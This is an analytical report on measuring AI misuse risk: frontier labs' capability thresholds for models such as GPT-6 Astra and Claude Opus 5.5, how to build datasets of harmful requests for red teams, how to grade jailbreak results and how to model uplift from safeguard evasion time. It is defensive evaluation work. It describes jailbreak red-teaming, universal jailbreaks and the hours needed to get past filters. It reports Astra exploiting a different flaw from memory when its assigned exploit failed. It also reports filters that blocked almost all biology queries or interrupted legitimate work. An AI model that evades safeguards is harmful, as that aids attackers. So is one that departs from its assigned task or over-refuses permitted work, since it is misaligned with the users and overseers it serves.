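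The Forum also says its members connect threat models to tests by writing out the steps in an attack, identifying the stages where AI help would be necessary or a large advantage, and matching those stages to particular evaluations. Most of their frameworks include two cyber thresholds, one for models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and one for models that can run an attack from start to finish alone. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of previously unknown flaws as a major step up. The companies have not agreed on how much uplift is "significant" or which defences count as state of the art, so two of them could apply similar thresholds to the same model and reach different findings.

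Some companies have no cyber threshold. When Jackson and colleagues surveyed the frameworks, xAI relied on what it called a basic refusal policy, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk without setting a threshold.

### How OpenAI found Astra to be Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after a few days of evaluations, it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and monitored every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and on 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

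Most of the tests covered one part of the threshold, the ability to develop exploits for unknown flaws in hardened systems. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, the browser-exploit benchmark. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because some of the flaws were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second benchmark from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws during the test.

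In the expert-led trials, OpenAI gave Astra a goal, source code, standard research tools and up to 64 sub-agents. Its specialists supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to contribute ideas. Astra compromised a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts later found that the build it attacked lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public release. In the second trial, it went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

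These trials are strong evidence about one browser and one operating system. The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and exploits of every severity, so experts had to judge that success on these targets would carry over to others. The outside security company Irregular found more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, and Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included severe flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. The results may differ partly because the organisations define "hardened" differently.

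A model can also meet OpenAI's threshold by devising and carrying out a novel attack from a high-level goal. The closest test of this was Irregular's set of ten long offensive scenarios. Astra completed nine of them at least once, and its average success rate was 59 per cent. OpenAI doesn't specify whether Astra met this part of the threshold, the part about exploits, or both. The plain description in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) matches the part about exploits but is worded more loosely. It has "well-protected systems" instead of "hardened real-world critical systems", and "without a person guiding each step" instead of "without human intervention". Astra fits this looser description more clearly than the formal one. If OpenAI erred, it erred on the side of caution, and the result was delay and extra restrictions.

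Finding and exploiting flaws is only part of a pathway. OpenAI modelled the rest in three scenarios: self-spreading malware that attacks a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. For each scenario, the company assessed whether Astra reduces the skill, time, money or effort that both well-resourced groups and smaller operations would need. No one can safely test how much damage such an attack would do, so that part of the assessment relies on expert judgement. OpenAI also planned for harmful actions the model might take without a malicious user, which are not misuse.

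The finding led to restrictions on access. In tests with its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to create proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous. With Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders, it completed 92 per cent. OpenAI initially limited advanced security work to a small group of testers, and applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to security.

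OpenAI ran automated searches for jailbreaks before the release, one part of which used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. It found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and added protections against them. Four outside red-teaming companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient, relying on an internal report of which it has published only a summary. Reaching the highest threshold delayed and restricted the release but did not prevent it.

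### How Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 between two thresholds

Anthropic relied more on comparison with another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, when it assessed Claude Opus 5.5. The Opus 5.5 *System Card* (22 September 2026) treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The two models differed only modestly in the evaluations, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had led Anthropic to place Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts.

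The two thresholds concern different actors. A CB-1 model would significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree produce a known weapon. A CB-2 model could stand in for the world's leading specialists while someone develops a new weapon. Since nobody can test the whole development process, experts have to judge whether the model's remaining weaknesses would actually hinder an attacker.

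Comparing models saves work, and Anthropic had done it before. It also placed Claude Opus 5, the previous Opus model, at CB-1 but below CB-2. The blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic carried over this model's findings from other models. Anthropic treated it as past the thresholds that earlier models had passed, and as below the remaining thresholds because it was about as capable as Mythos.

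This approach can go wrong over a series of models. Suppose experts regard a gain of under five points on some test as modest, and each of four successive models scores four points higher than the one before. Each comparison shows only a modest difference, yet the last model scores 16 points higher than the model the experts originally examined. A company can avoid this by always comparing with the same reference model. Checking for specific weaknesses, as Anthropic did with Opus 5.5, also helps because it shows whether the original reason for the finding still holds.

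When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 in June, it placed the model below CB-2 but called this a much less clear judgement than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By then, Anthropic had changed the CB-2 threshold. The older version focused on help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas, and the newer one requires a model to replace world-leading experts from start to finish. Anthropic calls this change a clarification. That would be accurate if both versions led to the same finding for every model, but Mythos 5 is an obvious case where they might not.

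For Opus 5.5, Anthropic used the same expanded biological safeguards as for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August to reduce false alarms, but continued to block dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Research organisations affected by the blocks can apply for verification, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (Help Net Security, 2026). Verification would work better against pathways that involve a novice, who usually has no institution to vouch for them, than against pathways that involve a scientist misusing a genuine position.

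Anthropic has also restricted cyber work by sending most security tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, and temporarily widening its safety margin against jailbreaks. It reports its cyber tests separately from the findings under its scaling policy, and it saw no indication that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities. A company can evidently adopt strong safeguards without first finding that a model has crossed a threshold.

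### The dispute over capability thresholds

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that many thresholds depend only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and are weakly connected to evidence. They find that companies' thresholds are typically not based on specific threat models, while governments' thresholds are vague. They want thresholds to be quantitative, so that people can see when a model is approaching one.

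One of their examples closely resembles the small-firm extortion. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations within a month, and demanded as much as $500,000 to keep it private. OpenAI did not treat any of its models as High in cyber until February 2026. Anthropic, whose staff investigated the case, had a policy in 2025 that described dangerous cyber capabilities but assigned them no risk level. The companies' thresholds are meant for much larger disasters, so a model that stays below them can still help a criminal extort a small firm.

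OpenAI's biology tests for Astra show how much a risk classification depends on the company's judgement as well as the model's scores. OpenAI used four tests for the High level, and set the pass mark for three of them at about the 80th percentile of expert scores. Astra passed three of the four. On one of those three, it scored 63 per cent against a pass mark of 80, and passed only because OpenAI also counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90. This is cautious, since a model may refuse questions that it could answer. OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution, and noted that laboratory studies with people might change the conclusion. For three new tests of the Critical level, the company chose provisional pass marks after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts.

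Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network, a model in which the probability of each factor depends on other factors linked to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that experts see a 20 per cent chance that a new model could guide a novice through the small-firm extortion. The model then passes a benchmark that 90 per cent of models with this ability would pass, along with 30 per cent of models without it. The probability that the model has the ability rises to

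(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

By this calculation, it is more likely than not that the model lacks the ability despite passing, whereas under a threshold tied to the benchmark, the pass would be conclusive. If the model failed instead, the probability that it has the ability would fall to about 3 per cent. The modeller can link this result to other factors, such as the number of attackers, and update the whole network when new evidence arrives. The right figures are hard to find because few people have measured how often models with and without real-world usefulness pass a given benchmark. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with phishing and do not propose a definitive threshold.

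*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025), from SaferAI, raises a related problem with "if-then" rules, under which a company applies certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. If the company hasn't stated how much risk it will accept, outsiders can check whether it applied the safeguards it promised, but not whether those safeguards were enough. The paper proposes that the company first set a limit on risk, then work out how strong the safeguards must be at each level of capability to stay within it.

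Capability thresholds have two advantages that are hard to replace. A company can apply them before any harm has been recorded. For example, nobody has data for estimating how often attacks with novel AI-designed weapons would happen. OpenAI could restrict work on Astra after a few days of tests, without waiting for an estimate of expected losses. Thresholds are also fairly easy to check. Outsiders can compare OpenAI's definition of Critical with Irregular's results and argue about whether they match, and anyone with both versions of CB-2 can see what Anthropic changed.

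Risk estimates give a company more room to reach the answer it wants. If plausible values are 100 to 1,000 attempts a year, a 5 to 20 percentage point increase in the success rate, and a loss of $20,000 to $100,000 per successful attempt, the added harm could range from $100,000 to $20 million a year. A company with a threshold of $5 million a year could defend deciding either that the threshold had been crossed or that it hadn't. Even so, the company has to state its assumptions to make the calculation, and critics can then dispute them one by one.

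Anthropic has moved partly towards the critics' position. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 gives less weight to yes-or-no thresholds and more to overall risk assessments. Anthropic now publishes these assessments in regular Risk Reports.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, asks for both approaches. The Code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and requires signatories to examine several risks, including cyber offence and chemical and biological weapons. For each risk, they develop scenarios, use them to model the risk, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, though not necessarily as a number. They also define measurable risk tiers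 in terms of capabilities, and may add risk estimates. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. OpenAI's framework has no cyber level above Critical, so to meet this requirement for Astra, the company would have to add one or define separate tiers for the Code.

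## Building a dataset of harmful requests for one pathway

A developer whose model has crossed a capability threshold needs to know how hard it is to get dangerous help past its safeguards. To find out, the developer lists the requests an attacker on the chosen pathway would make, and a red team tries to get the model to answer them. For the small-firm extortion pathway, the list would range from requests about choosing a victim to those about collecting the ransom.

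Clymer and colleagues call this list the dataset of harmful requests. The developer uses it to measure effort by plotting, for each member of the red team, the number of requests answered against the hours spent getting past the safeguards. One member might get five requests answered in the first ten hours and only three more in the next thirty. The developer then feeds these curves into the uplift model. The AI Security Institute explains that this model estimates how much the extra effort dissuades attackers.

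### How the dataset differs from other tests

A capability benchmark, such as the proxy tasks that Shah and colleagues describe, measures whether a model can do a task. The request dataset is useful only once the model's capability has been established. If the model couldn't answer a request before safeguards were added, a red team learns nothing about those safeguards when it fails to get an answer.

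A general refusal benchmark usually covers many kinds of harm. The tester sends each request in a fixed form and counts how many the model refuses. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), for example, sorts its prompts into 11 broad categories of harm. A model could refuse 99 per cent of such a list and still comply with someone who spends an afternoon on one request. A high refusal rate can also come from blocking too much. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so the model would have scored very well on any list of dangerous biology requests, whether or not its filters could distinguish weapons work from ordinary research.

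Measuring the effort an attack takes shows differences that a refusal rate can hide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared several of Anthropic's filter systems by having red teams seek answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got useful answers to more than five of the eight. Red teamers found 13 such attacks on an older system in 695,000 queries and two on a newer one in 226,000, about half the rate. Four of the attacks on the older system got answers to all eight questions, and the red teamers reported that these took an average of 27 hours to find. The only attack that did so on the newer system took 100 hours. One attack is weak evidence that the typical effort rose fourfold, but AISI has also seen effort increase. Computer Weekly reports that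 the time its red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

### Rules for choosing the requests

The choice of requests depends on what the safeguards are supposed to prevent. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, sets out a five-step process that begins with stating this as a requirement. The developer then lists its safeguards, documents evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. AISI's example of a requirement is that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks. A dataset based on that requirement would have to cover the whole domain. AISI also recommends naming the threat actors and any assumptions, which narrows the task. If the requirement is to stop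 a novice with an ordinary account from getting the help needed to extort a small firm, the people building the dataset know whose requests to write.

Clymer and colleagues also say that the dataset should include requests for every stage of the pathway, because safeguards that work well at one stage may be weak at another. A developer that tested only requests to write malware would not notice if its model freely helped users break into a victim's network. Covering every possible route is impractical, so they accept a smaller set that collectively represents them.

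The dataset's share of requests at each stage should match a real attacker's. If half the dataset concerned a stage with weak safeguards, but attackers made only a tenth of their requests at that stage, the red team would seem to progress much faster than an attacker could. Clymer and colleagues suggest getting the proportions from experts and human uplift studies. The logs of such a study record what people ask a model while working through a task, including where they get stuck and ask again. However, participants work on a lawful substitute for the crime and may never ask about the parts it leaves out, such as hiding from the police. A company's records of banned accounts come from real offenders, but those offenders had already adapted their requests to the safeguards of the time.

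Some requests are hazardous to share with a large red team. A good set of questions about a biological weapon, for example, would show readers what a weapon-maker needs to find out. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to test Anthropic's filters and gave them ten stand-in questions that were safe to share. Clymer and colleagues allow such stand-ins if the developer can justify them, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards to refuse the stand-ins as thoroughly as the real requests. Without that evidence, the safeguards could look weaker than they are, because filters may let a stand-in through for being less dangerous. They could also look stronger than they are, if the developer trained the filters mainly on the stand-ins. A small team with clearance to see the real requests could test a sample of both and compare how many hours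 it takes to get each kind past the safeguards.

The developer should also keep the requests, and the process for generating them, from the team that builds the safeguards. Otherwise that team might, even unintentionally, tune the filters to these requests, and the test would no longer indicate how the filters handle others. This rule is in tension with the justification for stand-ins, since the team can't train the safeguards on a topic it doesn't know about. A reasonable compromise is to give the team the list of topics but not the requests.

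The requests also become less secret during testing. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer adds newly discovered jailbreaks to its training data every day, so information about the requests gradually reaches the safeguards. Using new requests solves this but makes results harder to compare over time. Cunningham and colleagues changed both the questions and the payments before testing their next system. Its rate of high-risk vulnerabilities was almost identical to the previous system's, but because the questions differed, this is weak evidence that the two are equally strong.

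Finally, a request in the dataset stands for a piece of information, and its exact wording doesn't matter. Clymer and colleagues let the red team ask for the information in any way it likes and assemble an answer from several conversations. Real attackers have the same freedom, so a test with fixed wording would overestimate how well the safeguards work.

### Grading the answers

Clymer and colleagues grade each answer on a scale from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the pre-mitigation model's. Sharma and colleagues developed a way to automate this grading. A model without safeguards answers each question, and a language model compiles a rubric of the key points in those answers. Another language model counts how many of these points appear in an answer obtained by the red team. If the answers from the model without safeguards contain ten points on average and the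 red team's answer contains four, the grade is 0.4.

The grade is relative to what the model can do without safeguards, so it is easy to interpret for one model but hard to compare across generations. Suppose a later model gives 20 points without safeguards and eight with them. The grade is still 0.4, although the attacker now gets twice as much information. A developer that always accepts grades below 0.5 would allow more and more help as its models improve. A grade of 1 also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the model may be wrong even without safeguards.

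Many studies convert the scale to pass or fail. Both Anthropic studies count a question as answered if the response gets at least half the unguarded score. Under this rule, ten answers graded 0.45 count as no successes, even though someone with relevant training might be able to fill in the rest. If the developer keeps the full scale and adds up the grades, these partial answers count, but two half-answers are then worth one full answer, even though a novice who needs complete instructions may be unable to use either.

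The graders also make mistakes. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compared an automated grader with human labels on 600 attempts and found that the two agreed in 89 per cent of cases. The grader wrongly reported success in only 2.3 per cent of failed attempts, but missed 23.6 per cent of successful ones. The miss rate was 33 per cent in biology and 11.4 per cent in cyber offence. Missed successes are the worse error for a safety case because they make safeguards look stronger than they are. Sharma and colleagues had the opposite problem. Their rubrics sometimes gave high scores to long answers full of general or irrelevant detail, which were much less useful than the unguarded model's answers.

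How much the red team knows about the right answer affects the result too. Clymer and colleagues describe three arrangements:

- The red team doesn't know the answer and loses heavily for each wrong submission. This is the most realistic, because a novice who follows bad instructions also loses time.
- The red team doesn't know the answer but can submit without penalty, at most once every five minutes. Clymer and colleagues use this one.
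- The red team knows the answer in advance. This makes the task easiest, so it is the most cautious of the three.

The answer to a stand-in may be on the internet, and a red team that can look it up no longer resembles a novice who doesn't know it. This is a reason to consider the last arrangement, telling every member the answer, which at least puts them all in the same position.

### Weighting the stages

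Suppose, with invented figures, that a dataset for the small-firm extortion has 100 requests in four stages, in the proportions an attacker would send them. After a fixed number of hours, the red team has obtained answers at these rates:

| Stage | Share of requests | Answered | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the malware | 40% | 5% | 2 points |
| Getting into the network | 30% | 10% | 3 points |
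| Spreading inside it | 20% | 40% | 8 points |
| Demanding and collecting the ransom | 10% | 60% | 6 points |

The weighted rate is 19 per cent (2 + 3 + 8 + 6). A plain average of the four stages is about 29 per cent, because it gives the small ransom stage the same weight as the large malware stage. The weighted rate is the better estimate of the share of an attacker's requests that would succeed.

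Neither figure shows whether the red team got help with the bottleneck. If the criminal struggles to prepare the malware, the safeguards block 95 per cent of the requests that matter most. If the criminal can buy malware but doesn't know how to collect a ransom safely, the model answers 60 per cent of those requests. The weighted rate is 19 per cent in both cases. A developer therefore needs to report the stages separately and say which ones the actor can't manage alone.

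Even the rate for one stage can be misleading, because it doesn't account for how many of the answers an attacker needs. Six answers out of ten are not enough if the attacker needs all ten, but one may be enough if the requests are alternative ways of doing the same thing.

Clymer and colleagues let red teamers start with the easiest requests, although a real attacker has to ask for what the next step requires. This is cautious, but it makes the total harder to interpret, because a team could reach a high total through ransom requests without ever getting help with the malware. They suggest, as one alternative, scoring the team by the smallest number of requests it fulfils in any category. In the example, the team fulfilled two malware requests, three on getting in, eight on spreading and six on the ransom, so it would score 2 instead of 19. That is sensible if the criminal needs the model's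 help at every stage, but if the criminal already has the malware, a score of 2 makes the safeguards look far too strong. The minimum should then cover only the stages where the criminal needs help.

### Requests that are hard to put on a list

Some steps consist mostly of requests that look harmless. Suppose a criminal sends 50 requests, of which 30 are ordinary questions about programming and networks. The model answers those 30 at once, but the criminal needs three hours of evasion to get each of the other 20 answered. The safeguards let through 60 per cent of requests without any effort if the dataset contains all 50, and none if it contains only the 20. The criminal needs 60 hours in either case, so the developer should report the total hours along with any percentage.

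A step is harder to cover when every request in it looks harmless. The people building the dataset may leave out all of these requests because none seems to belong on a list of harmful ones. Clymer and colleagues' rule about information helps because the builders can enter the result of the step as one item, and the grader can assess the answers together. The builders still have to recognise the combination in advance, and an expert who knows the pathway is most useful for this.

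Dual-use security work poses a different problem, because the developer wants to answer some of the requests. According to IT Brief, Anthropic divides cyber activity into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Anthropic counts ransomware development as prohibited and exploiting vulnerabilities as high-risk dual use, but lets all users look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. An extortionist might want all three kinds of help. A dataset without the dual-use requests covers only the most blatant part of the crime, but if it includes them, the safeguards will be marked as failing when they let through requests that the developer meant to allow.

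The developer could label each request with its category under the developer's own policy and report the results for each category separately. Answers to prohibited requests would then count as safeguard failures, and answers to low-risk requests as consequences of the policy. Both would still go into the uplift model, since the criminal gets the same help either way. The developer should also test the version of the model that the criminal can access. Astra, for example, would give completely different results on the same dataset under OpenAI's ordinary and vetted access.

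An answer the developer meant to block may also add nothing to the risk. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters with a wide safety margin, so they also block some benign and low-risk requests. Someone later reported a technique that got Fable 5 to demonstrate an exploit, a task within this margin. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. A red teamer who obtained it from Fable 5 could still earn the full grade of 1, because Clymer and colleagues' scale compares the answer only with what Fable 5 would produce without safeguards. Grading older public models' answers on the same rubric would show which requests have this problem.

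A dataset for a pathway made up of long agent tasks, like those in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, would have to consist of goals that the model pursues in a simulated network, because such tasks can't be split into separate questions. The grade could be the number of milestones the guarded model reaches divided by the number the unguarded model reaches. If the unguarded model reaches eight and the guarded one reaches six before a filter stops it, the grade is 0.75, but the harm prevented depends on what the last two milestones were. If the model had already copied the firm's files by the sixth, the filter acted too late, because the criminal could threaten to publish them. Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Timm and colleagues tested agents, so their results are little evidence of how well safeguards work on pathways like this.

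A measure that requires answers to most of the dataset can miss safeguard failures on pathways that need only a few answers. Sharma and colleagues looked for universal jailbreaks because they assumed that a novice needs reliable, detailed help with the vast majority of questions in a long process. None of the 113 reports they received answered all ten questions at half the unguarded level of detail, but over 30 answered the easiest question and four answered the hardest. If a pathway needed only the answer to the easiest question, the same results would be a serious failure of the safeguards. For such a pathway, the developer should measure the time to the first sufficient answer or set of answers.

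### Datasets in use

Three datasets from 2024 became common reference points. WMDP is a capability benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. HarmBench tests whether models refuse many kinds of harmful requests, and whether automated attacks can make them comply. AgentHarm tests whether models with tools carry out malicious multi-step tasks, which makes it closer to the agent tasks above. None of them follows one actor along one pathway, so their results can't replace results from a pathway dataset.

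Some newer work still uses broad sets like these. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) uses five categories of harm, including malware and hate speech, from the 11 in HEx-PHI, another 2024 collection. That is reasonable for research on how models produce harmful answers in general, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs a narrower dataset.

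Timm and colleagues' 2026 dataset is narrower and much more technical. It has 360 requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half are plainly harmful and fairly high-level. The other half are specific technical requests that a language model generated. Two experts rated each technical request on whether it made scientific sense, whether it was harmful beyond ordinary dual use, and whether someone could reword it to sound benign without changing its substance. The researchers revised requests that fell short. The experts partly disagreed on chemistry and explosives, where dangerous and legitimate work overlap.

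The selection makes grading less ambiguous, since an answer to one of these technical requests is almost certainly a safeguard failure. But it also removes the dual-use requests that an extortionist would often send. The technical cyber requests are spread evenly over six types of attack: stolen credentials, data theft, denial of service, malware, network intrusion and gaining higher privileges. Because the topics are types of attack rather than stages of a single crime, none is devoted to choosing a victim or collecting a ransom. A criminal also wouldn't ask about all six equally often. Timm and colleagues designed the dataset to compare companies' safeguards across domains, and an even spread is reasonable for that purpose. A developer testing the small-firm extortion pathway could start from the malware and intrusion requests, but would have to add the missing stages and change the proportions.

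Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic train their filters on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted topics. This approach is closer to a pathway in one respect, because their list for chemical weapons covers acquisition, production, formulation and delivery, much like a pathway's stages. The permitted topics keep the filters from blocking legitimate work. An early version, designed for robustness, refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, with a much longer list of permitted topics among other changes, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses the same idea for an open-weight filter, and its rules also specify which legitimate contexts to preserve, such as defensive analysis and journalism.

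Threat modellers who write the test requests from the pathway, without consulting the list used to generate the training data, have a chance of finding topics the list missed. Generating the test requests from the same list would save work, but any missing topic would then be absent from both the training data and the test, and the red team would never try it. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing test questions that malicious actors would need answered to gain uplift. Their results ranged from four successful reports to over 30, which is a good reason to follow this advice, since a developer could make the same filters look strong or weak just by changing the questions.

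## Building an uplift model for one pathway

A red team's results show how many hours it takes to get dangerous answers past the safeguards, but not how much harm those hours prevent. A criminal clearly gains nothing by spending two days extracting an answer that would save only four hours of searching. Clymer and colleagues propose an uplift model for less clear-cut cases, such as an answer that takes two days to extract and saves two weeks.

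The model treats safeguards as a delay. People who attempt a crime will spend only a limited amount of time on it, so the longer they spend getting around refusals, the less progress they make before they stop.

### From evasion time to expected harm

The calculation has five steps:

1. Threat modellers estimate how many attempts people make on the pathway each year, how long the attempts last, and how much damage a success does.
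2. They estimate how the chance of success grows with time spent when no AI assistant is available.
3. They use capability test results to estimate the same curve for people who have the pre-mitigation assistant.
4. They stretch this second curve by the time the red team needed to evade the safeguards, which gives a curve for the safeguarded assistant.
5. They average each curve over the lengths of the attempts, multiply by the number of attempts and the damage, and subtract the result for no assistant from the result for the safeguarded one.

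In symbols, a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage per success, and T is the time someone invests in an attempt. T varies from person to person, and f(t) describes how common each length is. The three success curves are p_none(t), p_pre(t) and p_post(t), for no assistant, the pre-mitigation assistant and the safeguarded assistant. The risk in any of the three situations is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

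The integral is the average chance of success, in which common lengths count for more than rare ones. The uplift is the difference between two such risks:

U = R_post − R_none

Two more inputs link the curves. Q is the number of harmful requests an actor makes per day with the pre-mitigation assistant, and E(r) is the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. The link is

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

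On the right, r/Q is the number of days in which someone gets r answers from an assistant without safeguards. On the left is the longer time in which the same person gets the same answers from the safeguarded one. The chance of success is equal on both sides because the person has learned the same things. If every request costs c days of evasion, the equation simplifies to

p_post(t) = p_pre(t ÷ (1 + Qc))

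The paper's printed formula for R_none mistakenly uses the pre-mitigation curve where the definitions require the no-assistant curve. A developer who copied it would calculate a negative uplift for any safeguards that slow people down.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. People make 100 attempts a year on a pathway, and each success causes $50 million in damage. An actor makes two requests a day, and getting each one past the safeguards takes half a day.

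| Length of attempt | Attempts a year | Success, no assistant | Success, pre-mitigation | Success, safeguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 90 days | 30 | 0.5% | 3% | 1% |
| 180 days | 10 | 1% | 8% | 3% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.31 | 2.0 | 0.72 |

The last column comes from stretching the pre-mitigation curve to twice its length in time. The actor makes two requests per day of useful work and loses half a day to evasion on each, so only half of any attempt is useful time. A 30-day attempt contains 15 useful days, a 90-day attempt 45, and a 180-day attempt 90. With the pre-mitigation assistant, the chance of success is 0.2 per cent after 15 days, 1 per cent after 45 and 3 per cent after 90, and these are the values in the column.

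Without safeguards, the assistant would add 1.69 successes a year (2.0 − 0.31), or $84.5 million in expected damage. With safeguards, it adds 0.41 (0.72 − 0.31), or $20.5 million. The safeguards therefore prevent $64 million in expected damage a year. The misprinted formula would give an uplift of minus $64 million, which is the benefit of the safeguards with its sign reversed.

The safeguards halve useful time but cut expected successes by almost two thirds, because most of the progress on this pathway comes late. The same delay would prevent fewer successes if people made most of their progress early. For example, if the pre-mitigation chance of success were 2.5 per cent after 45 days and 3 per cent after 90, losing the second 45 days would reduce an attacker's chance of success by only a sixth.

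The most persistent people also account for much of the risk. Only a tenth of the attempts last 180 days, but they produce 0.2 of the 0.41 added successes. A developer who assumed nobody persists beyond three months would miss nearly half the uplift.

### What "no assistant" means

Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift against conventional tools. This baseline is clear when the alternative is a search engine, but less clear when the alternative is another company's AI model, because R_none could then refer to a world without this assistant or a world without any useful AI.

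The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose a rival's freely available model would give the actors in the example 1.2 successes a year. Measured against that model, an assistant that allows 0.72 successes a year adds nothing. But if the assistant had weaker safeguards, the rival could make the same argument about its own model, and each company could use the other's model to justify its own while the total harm grew.

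Anthropic distinguishes the two questions in a Risk Report on its models with ASL-3 protections, the stricter safeguards it uses against chemical and biological weapons. "Marginal" risk is the risk beyond what other developers' systems already pose, and "absolute" risk is the risk if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Anthropic judges the contribution to catastrophic risk to be very low but not negligible in both cases. Calculating both takes little extra work once the uplift model exists, and shows readers how much of a low estimate depends on other companies' carelessness.

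A baseline without AI is also getting harder to measure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* defines its baseline as a world where attackers' AI could not solve even the easiest benchmark task. The SaferAI team could support this baseline with attack statistics from before criminals used AI widely. Newer statistics already include AI-assisted attacks, so a developer who takes p_none from them will set the baseline too high and underestimate the uplift.

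### Attackers who would do better without the assistant

The equation for the safeguarded curve has no lower limit, so it can give people a lower chance of success with the assistant than without it. Suppose that each request in the example takes two and a half days to get past the safeguards. Only a sixth of the time is then useful, so a 90-day attempt contains 15 useful days and a 180-day attempt contains 30. Their chances of success are 0.2 and 0.5 per cent, compared with 0.5 and 1 per cent without the assistant. If the shortest attempts succeed 0.05 per cent of the time, the total is 0.14 successes a year, compared with 0.31 without the assistant. The calculation implies that releasing the assistant prevents $8.5 million of harm a year.

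An attacker who gets nowhere with the assistant can simply stop using it. The obvious correction is to use whichever chance is higher at each length of attempt:

p_post(t) = max{p_none(t), p_pre(t ÷ (1 + Qc))}

Applying the limit only to the total can understate the uplift. If the assistant added $5 million through long attempts and appeared to save $4 million through short ones, the calculated uplift would be $1 million instead of the real $5 million.

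Uplift can be negative, because people do waste time on tools that don't help them. In two of the SaferAI team's scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware against large firms, the estimated risk with 2025 AI was below the baseline. Language models simulating experts produced these estimates, on the grounds that the tools would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. Part of the drop was an artefact of the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline's. Even where the effect is real, it is a poor argument for safety, because attackers can learn to stop wasting time on the tools.

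The corrected formula may still give too low an estimate. It assumes the attacker uses the assistant either for everything or not at all. A sensible attacker would ask it only the questions that are quick to get answered, or that save more time than they take, and do the rest by other means. This mixed approach could do better than either curve shows.

### How evasion time builds up

The half-day per request in the example could come from very different safeguards. Suppose finding a bypass takes one day, the bypass then works for every request, and the developer patches it a day later. At two requests a day, each day of searching yields two answers, or half a day per answer. If the developer took 30 days to patch the bypass, one day of searching would yield 60 answers. A 90-day attempt would then have about 87 useful days, and its chance of success would be close to the 3 per cent for an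 assistant without safeguards.

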